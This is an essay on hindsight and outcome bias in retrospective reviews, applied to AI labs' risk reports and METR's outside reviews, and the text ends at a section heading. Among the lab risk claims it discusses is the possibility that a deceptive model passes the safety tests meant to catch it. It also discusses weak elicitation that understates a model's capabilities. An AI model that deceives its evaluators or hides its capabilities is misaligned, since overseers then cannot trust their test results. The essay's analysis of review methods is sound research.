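# How well forecasters and evaluators judge their own past performance

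## Forecasts, evaluations and what it means to review them

A retrospective is a review of past forecasts, evaluations or decisions in the light of what happened. Weather services and the companies that build the most advanced AI systems carry them out. People who review their own work tend to rate it more highly than outsiders who check the outcomes do. Part of the gap arises because people who know how something turned out tend to remember their own forecasts as better than they were. The rest comes from how they grade loosely worded predictions, how they explain failures, and how hard they look for outcomes that would count against them. The gap matters in AI because the companies themselves judge how dangerous their models are and later review those judgments.

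### The labs and METR

People in the field call these companies labs. The main ones are Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Google DeepMind and Meta. Anthropic will come up most often, because it has committed to publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also has a large stake in what those reports conclude. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the company's stock market launch on 19 November 2026, which raised more than $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion.

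The recurring outside reviewer is METR (short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies whether the developers of advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. It is funded mostly by donations and has taken no money from AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models. It has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. In October 2026, a METR team began to receive "employee-like access" at Anthropic, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A month later, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. METR depends on these companies for access to information and for permission to publish it.

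### Terms that are easy to confuse

A forecast is a statement about what will happen, ideally with a probability and a date, such as "a 30% chance of rain here on Tuesday". "The weather may turn" hardly qualifies, because nothing that happens on Tuesday could count against it.

Resolution is the decision, after the fact, about whether the forecast event occurred. It is distinct from the event itself because somebody has to decide, for example, whether four drops on the airport gauge just before midnight count as rain. This is a minor issue for weather, but when the forecast is a claim such as "AI will dramatically speed up research", most of the argument can be about whether it came true.

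A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or tends to do, something dangerous. Testers might give the model a long hacking task, or put it in a situation where it could deceive a user and watch what it does. The result describes one model under test conditions, and turning it into a forecast requires assumptions. For example, moving from the result "the model failed the hacking test" to the forecast "nobody will do serious damage with this model" requires assumptions about who the users are, which safeguards will hold, and whether the testers drew out everything the model could do.

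A risk rating is a lab's overall judgment of a danger from its models, based on its safeguards as well as test results. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) gave four ratings. It rated the risk of sabotage by its models and the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from automated research as "very low", and the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

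A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a lab has said in advance that it will treat a model as more dangerous. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two thresholds, "High" for capabilities that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm and "Critical" for those that could open unprecedented new ones. Under the framework, OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

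A model can reach a capability threshold and still receive a low risk rating, because the threshold concerns what the model can do and the rating concerns the danger that remains once safeguards are in place. In February 2026 Anthropic found that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had high levels of biology and chemistry knowledge, kept it under enhanced protections, and still rated the risk from known kinds of weapon as very low. If that rating proved wrong, a reviewer would need to know whether Anthropic had misjudged the model's ability or the protections.

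A self-assessment is a retrospective by the people or organisation whose work is being judged. An outcome audit is a check of past claims against recorded outcomes by someone who did not make the claims. In AI, most of what looks like an outcome audit is an outsider's review of an argument. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk of catastrophic misbehaviour by the company's deployed models was very low. Anthropic published two reviews alongside the report, one internal and one by METR. METR (2026) later reviewed one section of the February 2026 report, which argued that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. Reviews like these can expose bad reasoning, and METR had access to non-public material. But a sound argument can still lead to a false conclusion, and only a later check of the outcomes would show that.

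Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the voluntary framework that governs its risk reports, requires the company to look back at changes in its safeguards, certain decisions to use new models internally, and safety goals it missed. These required reviews do not include checking whether earlier risk ratings were right. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to check its conduct, but that check covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

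### Five steps in any retrospective

Whoever does the reviewing has to get through the same five steps, and each can go wrong in its own way.

1. Recover what the forecaster or evaluator claimed. Without a written record, people rebuild the claim from memory, and knowledge of the outcome leaks in.
2. Find out what happened. A reviewer who does not search, or searches only where good news is likely, will find few failures.
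3. Decide whether the claim and the outcome match. Loose wording leaves room to count a near miss as a hit.
4. Explain any miss. Once the ending is known, it is easy to settle on a cause that flatters the people involved, or to blame them for missing something nobody could have seen.
5. Revise the next estimate. People may change nothing, or change the wording or the standard so that the same miss no longer counts as one.

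A small case from Anthropic shows all five. In October 2024 the company reviewed its first year under the policy, and the findings are still on its website. Anthropic had committed in writing to run its evaluations every three months, but it finished the latest round three days late. It compared the result with the commitment strictly and counted the delay as a failure to meet the full letter of the policy. It explained that the delay had let its teams refine their methods for drawing out a model's abilities, "resulting in higher-quality evaluations". It then lengthened the interval to six months.

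Three days hardly matter, and Anthropic deserves credit for reporting them unprompted. The first three steps went smoothly because the date was fixed. The explanation and the revision are more telling, because there the company had latitude. It explained the lapse as a benefit and relaxed the rule, which made another lapse less likely. Both may have been sensible. The same review disclosed a more serious problem: some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best, which can make a model look less capable than it is. Anthropic judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low, and found that all the lapses together "posed minimal risk". No outsider checked either judgement against outcomes as part of that exercise. The review also covered promises, which are easier to check than predictions because the company knows what it did.

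### Calibration and the Brier score

When predictions include numbers, the third step can be done with arithmetic. The standard tool is a score that Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). Forecasters at the time sometimes chose their forecasts to suit the grading system, which Brier called "hedging" or "playing the system", and his score was designed to give them no reason to do so.

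In the form now common, which the University of Virginia Library explains in *A Brief on Brier Scores*, the reviewer writes 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtracts that from the stated probability, squares the difference, and averages over all the forecasts:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

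Suppose a forecaster gave 30% to an event that then happened. The score is (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49, a good deal worse than a shrug of 50% would have earned. A year later the forecaster looks back without notes and remembers having said 60%. Now the score is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16, comfortably better than the shrug. The forecast is the same one. A slip of thirty points in memory has cut the penalty by two thirds and turned a poor call into a decent one. (Brier's own formula adds up the errors for "rain" and "no rain" and so runs from 0 to 2. On his scale the two scores would be 0.98 and 0.32.)

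As Brier intended, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is 30%. If that belief is right, saying 30% gives an expected score of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21, while saying either 60% or 0% gives 0.30, which is worse. A forecaster who puts down false certainties, Brier wrote, "is fooling nobody but himself". The score only encourages honesty if the forecast is fixed before the outcome is known, because anyone who may restate it afterwards can easily game the score.

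A single forecast is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since things with a 30% chance do happen. With many forecasts, a reviewer can check calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. About 70% of the events given a 70% chance should have happened. But well-calibrated forecasts can still be of little use. Brier gave an example of ten forecasts in which it rained three times. Someone who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.21 on today's scale. The actual forecasts scored better, at about 0.095, because the forecaster could partly tell the wet periods from the dry ones. Similarly, a lab that called every risk "low" might be right on average but give no warning about a model whose risk was high.

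### Why a lab's claims are harder to check than a weather forecast

Brier's colleagues forecast rain over six-hour periods. They had three things that a lab's risk rating usually lacks: a written number, a new result several times a day, and an outcome that anyone with a rain gauge could confirm.

In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment, the danger that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend, as "very low", which could mean one chance in a hundred or one in ten thousand. In August the company raised the rating to "low", as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The labels show the direction of the change but not its size, and no one can compute a Brier score from them without numerical probabilities.

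Even a threshold with a number in it can be ambiguous. Anthropic once described its threshold for automated AI research as compressing two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI improves or the productivity of researchers, and doubling research effort does not necessarily double the results. Two honest reviewers with all the relevant facts could therefore have disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. In April 2026, Anthropic reworded it to specify the rate of progress. The current version gives the example that if progress in a normal year is equivalent to a ninefold increase in scale, double the rate would be roughly an 81-fold increase.

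The events that matter most are catastrophes, which are so rare that a year without one is weak evidence for any rating. Many of the claims are also that something is absent. In February, Anthropic did not believe that Claude Opus 4.6 had "dangerous coherent goals", or that it was good enough at deception to invalidate the company's evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes the heading "Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". A single clear discovery could count heavily against a claim like that, but finding nothing supports it only as far as the search was good. The February claim about deception bears on the quality of the search itself, because a sufficiently deceptive model could pass the tests meant to catch it.

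AI labs are finding it harder to establish that a model lacks a given capability. When Anthropic decided in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of its threshold for automated research, it added that "confidently ruling out" the threshold was becoming increasingly difficult and took assessments "more subjective than we would like". On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it had yet to release. Publishing this was responsible, but the statement is odd to grade. It described the state of OpenAI's evidence, so it would still have been true if Astra later proved to lack the ability. To check it, a reviewer would need the test results and expert opinions that OpenAI had at the time.

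## Hindsight bias: remembering forecasts as better than they were

When there is no written record of a forecast, reviewers usually have to ask the forecaster what it was, and hindsight bias distorts the answer. Hindsight bias is the tendency, after learning an outcome, to overestimate how predictable it was or how well one predicted it.

The American psychologist Paul Meehl was irritated that clinicians discussing a case claimed to have known all along how it would turn out. According to Scientific American's *The perils of hindsight judgment*, the graduate student Baruch Fischhoff came across Meehl's paper in a seminar at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem and wondered whether people in general did the same.

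### Recalling forecasts of Nixon's trips

Richard Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in the first half of 1972 offered a good test because nobody knew what would come of them and newspapers would soon report the results. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) asked students at two Israeli universities to judge one or both trips, giving each of fifteen possible outcomes per trip a probability from 0 to 100%. The outcomes included Nixon meeting Mao at least once and the United States and the Soviet Union agreeing on a joint space programme.

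The students did not know that a second questionnaire was coming. Fischhoff and Beyth questioned some of them again two weeks later and others several months later, asking them to recall their original probabilities. If students could not remember a probability, they were to give the one they would have given on the eve of the trip. The students then marked which events they believed had happened. Both rounds were completed by 116 students.

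Leaving aside students whose errors balanced out, about three quarters tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after several months. The bias was weaker for events they believed had not happened. For these events, 57% tended to remember giving lower probabilities than they had, which is too close to half to rule out chance. Fischhoff and Beyth suggested that people may pay less attention to things that fail to occur.

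These percentages are shares of people, so they do not measure how far memories moved. To estimate that, Fischhoff and Beyth took the median recollection at each original probability and fitted lines through the results. According to those lines, a student who had given an event a 30% chance would typically remember giving it about 65% if they believed it had happened and about 26% if they believed it had not. These figures are rough, because some of the medians rest on five judgments or fewer. But ordinary forgetting would have blurred both recollections in the same way, so it cannot easily explain such a wide gap.

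The original forecasts had been fairly well calibrated, except that events the students considered very unlikely happened too often. According to the students' own reports of what happened, 10% of the outcomes they had given no chance occurred, as did 16% of those they had given a 5% chance. Hardly any of the outcomes they remembered putting below 30% had happened. Their remembered forecasts therefore left out the surprises that could have shown them they needed to change something. Fischhoff and Beyth gave the example of someone who puts an event at 30%, sees it happen and remembers having said 50%. That person may resolve to be ready next time for anything with a 50% chance, and will be unprepared again when another event they put at 30% happens.

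### An index of misremembering

How far a memory can drift towards the outcome depends on where it starts. A student who gave 95% to something that happened could inflate the figure by five points at most. A simple index allows for this by dividing the shift in memory by the distance between the original estimate and the outcome:

Hindsight index = (recalled estimate − original estimate) / (outcome − original estimate)

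The outcome counts as 100% if the event happened and 0% if it did not. For the earlier forecaster, who remembered 30% as 60% after the event happened, the index is (60 − 30) / (100 − 30) = 30/70, or 0.43. Accurate recall scores 0, and remembering complete certainty in the right answer scores 1. A negative index means the forecaster remembers the forecast as worse than it was. If the event did not happen, 30% recalled as 20% gives (20 − 30) / (0 − 30), or 0.33.

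The index determines how much a faulty memory reduces the Brier penalty. The remembered forecast misses the outcome by (1 − index) times the original miss, and the Brier score squares the miss, so the penalty is multiplied by (1 − index)². At an index of 0.43, this factor is about a third, which is why the forecaster's penalty fell from 0.49 to 0.16. The typical student in the Nixon study, who remembered 30% as 65%, would have an index of 0.50, and the penalty would fall by three quarters.

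The index can exaggerate trivial errors near the ends of the scale. Someone who recalls a 98% forecast as 99% also scores 0.50.

### Trying to ignore a known outcome

People often have no earlier forecast to recall. If they never estimated a project's chances, for example, they can only judge after it fails how likely failure would have seemed beforehand. Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes three experiments on such judgments.

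Fischhoff gave more than 350 students short accounts of real events without their endings. One account described a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The Gurkhas were few but fought bravely on ground that suited them, and the British officers learned caution "only after sharp reverses". There were four possible endings: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group read only the account. Each of four other groups read it with a different ending added as fact, so three of these groups received a false ending. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the facts in the passage.

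Students who read no ending put the probability of a British victory at 33.8% on average, while those who read that the British had won put it at 57.2%. The average probability of a Gurkha victory was 21.3% among students who read no ending and 38.4% among those who read that the Gurkhas had won. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events. In every one, students who read an ending gave it a higher probability than those who read none, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The ending also changed which facts seemed relevant. Students who believed the British had won rated the fact that officers had learned caution the hard way at 5.78 out of 7 for relevance, compared with 4.28 among students who had read no ending.

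Fischhoff then told another 80 students an ending and instructed them to answer as if they did not know it. They still rated the reported ending 9.2 points more likely than students who had not been told it, which was not significantly less than the earlier increase. In the remaining experiment, with 94 students, those who knew an ending guessed how students who did not know it had answered. They overestimated the probability those students had given that ending by 8.7 points.

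Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, review a literature that had grown to more than 800 papers. They call the method used in the Nixon study the memory design, because each person gives an estimate before the outcome and tries to recall it afterwards. In the hypothetical design, which Fischhoff used in the Gurkha study, separate groups make estimates, some told the outcome and some not.

The two designs measure different abilities. The memory design compares each person's recollection with the forecast that person wrote down, so someone who remembers the figure exactly shows no bias, even if they now feel that the event was bound to happen. The hypothetical design gives people no earlier forecast to remember. It tests whether they can set aside what they know, and it detects failure only as a difference between group averages, so no one could tell whether a particular student's answer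 of 57% was too high. A reviewer who has the original forecasts on file can avoid misremembering them but may still be unable to imagine not knowing the outcome.

### Three components and their causes

Roese and Vohs split hindsight bias into distorted memory, a sense of inevitability, and belief in one's own foresight.

Distorted memory ("I said it would happen") arises when people cannot retrieve their old estimate and have to rebuild it after learning the outcome. Learning the outcome strengthens their memory of facts that fit it, while facts that point the other way are less likely to come to mind, so the rebuilt estimate ends up closer to the outcome than the original was. In one experiment that Roese and Vohs describe, people learned that a company's shares had gone up or down, and their thoughts about the company then mostly matched the result they had heard.

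The sense that an outcome was inevitable ("It had to happen") comes from explaining it. The better the explanation people find, the more certain the outcome seems, so even a surprising outcome can come to look inevitable. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that people looking ahead can see that many causes might lead to many results, but that in hindsight they trace the one result that occurred to a few causes and neglect the role of chance.

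People's belief that they "knew it would happen" depends partly on how easily they can explain the outcome, because they mistake ease for certainty. In several experiments, participants who had to list two reasons for an outcome found it more foreseeable than participants who had to list ten, because ten reasons are hard to find. People also show the bias because they want the world to be predictable and want to think well of themselves. But wanting to think well of themselves can also reduce the bias. People who had some control over a setback tend to say that nobody could have seen it coming, while bystanders tend to say that they did.

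There is little evidence that these components are separate. Roese and Vohs rely mainly on one set of experiments, published in 2010, and themselves call the empirical basis sparse. The division is still useful because a remedy for one component may have no effect on another.

### How large the bias is

Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, pooled 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, which they called small. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, pooled 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.42. The two results are close, because a correlation of 0.17 is equivalent to about 0.35 standard deviations for groups of equal size.

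If estimates follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.39 means that about 65% of people who know an outcome rate it as more likely than the average person who does not know it, compared with 50% if there were no bias. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham estimated that the bias would change the decisions of between 0% and 27% of people, depending on the conditions. Both teams found larger effects for "almanac" questions, such as the distance between two cities, so results from trivia quizzes probably overstate the bias in reviews of real events.

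Attempts to replicate the original work have had mixed results. FORRT, a network that promotes reproducible research, lists three attempts to replicate Fischhoff's 1975 paper in its replication atlas. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, succeeded with 890 participants and an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, larger than the average in either meta-analysis. They also replicated an experiment from Slovic and Fischhoff's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* (1977), with 608 participants and an effect of 0.40. But Pinto (2024) found no significant difference between judgments made with and without knowing the outcome, and Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, concluded that the 1975 experiment has low replicability. These two failures don't overturn a literature of this size, but they are a reason not to expect the bias in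 every group and task.

### Forgetting errors and failing to learn from them

People who remember their forecasts as accurate have little reason to forecast differently. Meyvis, Ratner and Levav (2010) examined this in *Why Don't We Learn to Accurately Forecast Feelings?*, which reports five studies of how people predict their own emotions. People tend to overestimate how strongly and how long events will affect them.

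Supporters of the Philadelphia Eagles predicted how happy they would be five days after a Super Bowl defeat. Supporters of John McCain predicted how they would feel a week after an Obama victory in 2008. Students predicted how much their enjoyment of a middling jellybean would depend on whether they had just eaten their favourite or least favourite flavour. All three groups overestimated the effect, and all three later remembered their forecasts as closer to what they actually felt than they had been. The last column gives the hindsight index, calculated from the group averages with the actual feeling as the outcome.

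| Group | Forecast | Remembered forecast | Actual feeling | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 Eagles fans (happiness, 1 to 7) | 3.95 | 4.47 | 4.89 | 0.55 |
| 73 McCain supporters (happiness with the result, 1 to 9) | 1.89 | 2.44 | 2.73 | 0.65 |
| Jellybean tasters (difference in enjoyment, in points) | 29.8 | 12.4 | 10.3 | 0.89 |

In one study, background music affected how students remembered their own forecasts. In June 2008, 52 students tried to recall how happy they had expected to be if Obama became the Democratic nominee. Those listening to Mozart's *Eine kleine Nachtmusik* recalled an average forecast of 6.75 out of 9, and those listening to a sombre movement by Mahler recalled 5.54.

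In the remaining study, 40 students overestimated how much an important purchase would affect their happiness at the end of the semester. Those who remembered their forecasts fairly accurately then lowered their general belief in the lasting effect of purchases by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale. Those with larger memory errors lowered it by 0.27 points, too little to distinguish from no change. The correlation between memory error and belief change was statistically borderline, and it doesn't establish that bad memory caused the failure to learn.

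People can misremember their own guesses within minutes of making them. In *I would not have done that*, Sawa, Cremer and colleagues (2026) had 300 people play a game in which they uncovered hidden black squares on a grid while trying to avoid white ones. A little over two minutes after the first round, the players saw where the black squares had been and tried to repeat their original guesses, for a bonus of up to $2. They had touched 13.8 white squares on average in the first round, but touched only 8.6 in the repeat. Most players realised they had left some out, but even those who thought they had matched their original number touched about five fewer.

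This could be forgetting, since players who did badly had more moves to remember. Sawa and colleagues therefore ran two further experiments, with 100 people each, in which players had to remember only which of three boxes they had opened each turn in search of gems. Players recalled 70% of their successful choices and 63% of their unsuccessful ones in one experiment, and 69% and 62% in the other. The seven-point gap is modest, and the players were guessing in a game, without stating probabilities.

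Recall errors suggest how the gap arises. One of the three positions never held gems, and players gradually learned to avoid it. When they forgot a successful choice and picked one of the other two boxes instead, they picked the empty position only about 40% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Sawa and colleagues suggest that people reconstruct a past decision partly by deciding again with what they now know. But new knowledge did not always have this effect. In the grid game, players who had since learned that the boards were symmetrical remembered about as many misses as players who had not.

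### Whether hindsight bias is just learning

An outcome is evidence, so it is reasonable to change one's mind after learning it. Fischhoff and Beyth illustrated this with an urn that holds an unknown mix of red and blue balls. Someone draws four balls, replacing each one, and gets two of each colour. The chance of blue on the next draw looks like 50%. The fifth ball is blue, so the estimate should rise. If every possible mix was equally likely at the start, it rises to 4/7, or 57%. It is then correct to say that blue was probably a better than even bet before the fifth draw.

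This objection is strong against the experiment in which Fischhoff simply asked how likely each ending had been. Learning that the British won might have taught the students something about the war, and Fischhoff accepted that nobody can say what the correct probability of a unique event was. The objection is weaker when he told students to answer as if they did not know the ending. It fails entirely when people misremember their own estimates. The person at the urn estimated 50% before the fifth draw and would be wrong to claim to have said 57%, even if 57% is a good estimate now.

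Useful learning and false memory may still come from the same process. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* (Kreis, Hermann and colleagues, 2025) set out to replicate an experiment in which people estimated the values of some objects and later learned the true values. The participants remembered their estimates as closer to the truth than they had been, and also made better estimates for new objects. According to Roese and Vohs, knowledge gained in hindsight helps people decide what to do next but is a source of error when they judge what someone could have known earlier.

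A better defence of misremembering is that it can be a sensible guess. If forecasters forget the probability they gave an event, but know that their forecasts are usually good and that the event happened, it is reasonable for them to guess that the probability was high. But this guess is worthless in a retrospective, because it assumes the skill that the review is meant to test. Forecasters who fill gaps this way will conclude that their record is good even if it isn't.

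### Which remedies work

Fischhoff's experiments showed that telling people to disregard the outcome barely reduces hindsight bias. Expertise does not reliably reduce it either. Roese and Vohs note that Christensen-Szalanski and Willham linked expertise to a smaller bias, while Guilbault and colleagues, who defined expertise more strictly, found no relation. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studied political experts' forecasts, argued in 2005 that people may need to be humble about their past predictions to be realistic about what they can predict now.

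Meyvis and colleagues tested whether a written record of forecasts, which removes the need to remember them, also helps people learn. After the jellybean tasting, 22 students received their own earlier forecasts on top of their next set of papers, and 31 did not. Everyone then made the same kind of forecast about ice cream. Students who had seen their old forecasts predicted an effect 31.8 points smaller than they had for jellybeans, while the others reduced theirs by 11.9 points. The groups were small, but the treatment was also slight, since the experimenters presented the sheet as a way of keeping papers together and asked no questions about it.

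To guard against hindsight bias, people have to keep a record of their forecasts and look at it. Having made a forecast offers little protection by itself, since Fischhoff and Beyth found much the same bias among students who had never made one and were reconstructing what they would have said. The record needs numbers, because people who wrote only "very low" can still misremember the probability they had in mind. It also needs their reasons, because an outcome changes which facts seem to have been important, as with the Gurkha campaign.

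Records do much less to reduce the feeling that an outcome was inevitable. For that, Roese and Vohs recommend "considering the opposite", which means explaining how things could have gone differently. In one experiment, physicians learned a patient's symptoms and then the correct diagnosis. Those who had to give a reason why each competing diagnosis might have been right showed less hindsight bias than the others, though they still showed some. Roese and Vohs advise stopping at two or three alternatives, because people who struggle to think of more may conclude that nothing else could have happened.

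Roese and Vohs call considering the opposite consistently effective, but a meta-analysis by Guilbault and colleagues found that hindsight bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it than in other studies. These findings may conflict because the meta-analysis pooled every kind of attempt, so weak methods could have hidden the effect of a good one. It also compared studies that differed in other ways, whereas the physicians all judged the same case. Considering the opposite takes little effort and probably helps somewhat, but a reviewer who has the original forecast in writing does not need it to establish what the forecaster said.

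## Postmortems: judging what should have been foreseen

A written record can settle what a forecaster said but not whether a competent person would have said something else, which is usually what people want to know after a failure. Those who write a postmortem already know the outcome when they decide what the people involved should have foreseen and whether those people chose well given what they knew at the time.

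### Outcome bias

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision-maker knew. It differs from hindsight bias, which distorts estimates of probability. Suppose a physician recommends an operation that kills 8% of patients, and the patient dies. Hindsight bias would lead reviewers to say that the risk must have looked far higher than 8%, while outcome bias would lead them to think less of the recommendation because the patient died, even if they accept the 8% figure.

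To separate the two, Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, told people the probabilities and asked them to rate the thinking behind each decision. In the first of five experiments, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a bypass operation would relieve a man's chest pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. The students rated the physician's decision to operate 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Each student saw both versions, and many said they had remembered and repeated their earlier answer, so the design probably understated the bias.

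The students might have suspected that the physician knew more than the description included. Baron and Hershey therefore ran another experiment with gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where nobody could know more than the odds. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, 40 people rated his choice of the gamble at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. The gamble's result affected their ratings even when he turned it down. They rated his choice of the safe $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

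Outcomes also affect whom people trust. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine a classmate choosing which deck to draw a card from, with the student and the classmate each winning $20 if the card was red. Among students who read that the classmate had won twice, 18 became more willing to let the classmate choose again and one became less willing. Among those who read about two losses, five became more willing and 20 became less willing. Some of the students read about a losing classmate who had made the better choices, by switching away from a deck of unknown composition after drawing a black card from it.

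In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death, a difference of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient made the decision, the difference was 0.77 standard deviations. Both effects are large, but they come from a single scenario.

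Knowing that outcomes should not count does little to prevent outcome bias. Baron and Hershey asked eight of their first 20 students whether outcomes should affect the ratings. Seven said they should not, but still showed the bias. In the replication, only 44 people took that view, and they too rated the decision higher after a success (1.71) than after a death (0.96).

Outcomes can be fair evidence when reviewers do not know what the decision-maker knew. A bad result then makes it more likely that the decision-maker had, or should have had, worrying information. Baron and Hershey add that judging by outcomes is most useful when decision-makers have a motive to mislead their evaluators. An outsider who cannot see an AI lab's test results can therefore reasonably treat an incident as some evidence about the lab's decisions. That evidence should count for less as the lab opens more of its records.

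Outcome bias also affects which decisions are reviewed. Baron and Hershey observe that governments rarely set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well. If a lab releases a model after hurried testing and nothing goes wrong, it has no failure to write a postmortem about, and it may conclude that hurried testing is good enough.

### Heuer's three biases

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, applied the research on hindsight to reviews of intelligence work in a 1978 article, which the agency's Center for the Study of Intelligence (1999) later republished. He argued that the writers of intelligence reports, their readers and the investigators of failures each misjudge the work in a predictable way.

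Analysts overrate their past judgments. Heuer relied mainly on the experiment about Nixon's trips, but he also tried a small test at the CIA. He asked several analysts who had given numerical probabilities for events with clear outcomes to recall those numbers. The results were not clear-cut, but they tended to agree with the Nixon experiment. He had trouble finding people to test because CIA estimates seldom contained numbers and often concerned events that could not be clearly said to have happened or not.

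Readers underrate how much they learn from a report. In the experiments that Heuer cites, about 320 people answered 75 factual questions and stated how confident they were. One group then received 25 new questions with the correct answers marked, and had to respond as they would have without the marks. In one run they overestimated what they would have known on 19 of the 25 questions, and in another on 20. Someone who reads an accurate warning is likewise likely to feel that they learned little from it.

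People who investigate a failure think the event was easier to foresee than it was. Heuer's evidence is Fischhoff's experiment in which students read about the Gurkha war. Heuer wrote that learning an ending roughly doubled its perceived probability, which seems too strong. The four possible endings would average 25% each, and Fischhoff's average rise was 10.8 percentage points, an increase of about two fifths. According to the CIA's *Why Bad Things Happen*, critics also exaggerate how well they would have handled the problem and understate the difficulties the analysts faced.

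Heuer concluded that analysts' judgments are worse than the analysts believe and better than others believe. So when a company calls a failure unforeseeable and its critics call it obvious, both sides may be sincere and wrong in opposite directions. Taking the midpoint between their views is unreliable, because one error may be larger than the other, and sometimes one side is right.

Records made at the time help with the insiders' error. Heuer suggested that overseers ask whether the opposite outcome would also have looked predictable from the same information. If so, the information did not point clearly either way. They can also ask whether the work met the professional standards of the day. *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* (Riehle, 2025) describes this as one of three tests that intelligence agencies use, along with whether the assessment was accurate and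 whether it made a difference to a decision-maker. Riehle considers all three imperfect. An analyst can be wrong despite following every standard, or right by luck after ignoring them all.

### How to test a missed warning sign

Most postmortems of disasters mention warning signs that people missed. Roberta Wohlstetter, who studied the intelligence failure before Pearl Harbor, wrote that after the event "a signal is always crystal clear". Beforehand, the same signal is one of many and could mean several things.

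To find out whether a sign deserved attention, reviewers need to know how often it appeared when nothing followed. Suppose a sign appears before 80% of failures and in 5% of ordinary weeks, and that one week in 200 ends in failure. Over 4,000 weeks, the counts would be:

| | Sign | No sign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks with a failure | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Ordinary weeks | 199 | 3,781 | 3,980 |
| Total | 215 | 3,785 | 4,000 |

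The sign appears in 215 weeks, and failure follows in 16 of them. The same result comes from Bayes' rule:

P(failure | sign) = (0.8 × 0.005) / (0.8 × 0.005 + 0.05 × 0.995) = 0.074

The people on duty saw the sign 215 times, and 199 of those times no failure followed, so the chance of failure given the sign is about 7%. Investigators who look only at the 20 failures will see the sign in 16 of them and may think it was a clear warning.

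They may still have been wrong to ignore the sign, because it raised the chance of failure from 0.5% to 7%. A response that would reliably prevent the failure is worth making if it causes less than about 7% of the loss that the failure would cause. Pausing for an hour to avoid a week's outage would be worthwhile, and even a response that caused a large loss would be worthwhile if it prevented a catastrophe.

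The answer depends heavily on how often the sign appeared in ordinary weeks. If it appeared in 1% of them, the chance of failure given the sign would be 29%, and if it appeared in 20%, the chance would be 2%. Reviewers therefore need logs from uneventful periods, which organisations have less reason to keep or study. Reviewers can also use these logs to test the insiders' defence that an alarm "goes off all the time".

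A long list of possible signs makes the problem worse. Suppose a team watches 20 independent indicators, and each is abnormal in 5% of ordinary weeks. At least one will be abnormal in 64% of ordinary weeks, because 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64. Anyone who searches those indicators after a failure will probably find a "missed" warning, even if none of them had any connection with the failure.

A team that responds by acting on weaker signs will miss fewer failures but raise more false alarms, and a later inquiry can fault it for those. Tetlock and Mellers (2011) describe a similar problem in the reform of US intelligence after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Congress created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to make agencies share data and work together. The office still faced the old trade-offs, and Tetlock and Mellers argue that each one created new opportunities for criticism biased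 by hindsight.

### Three ways to run a review

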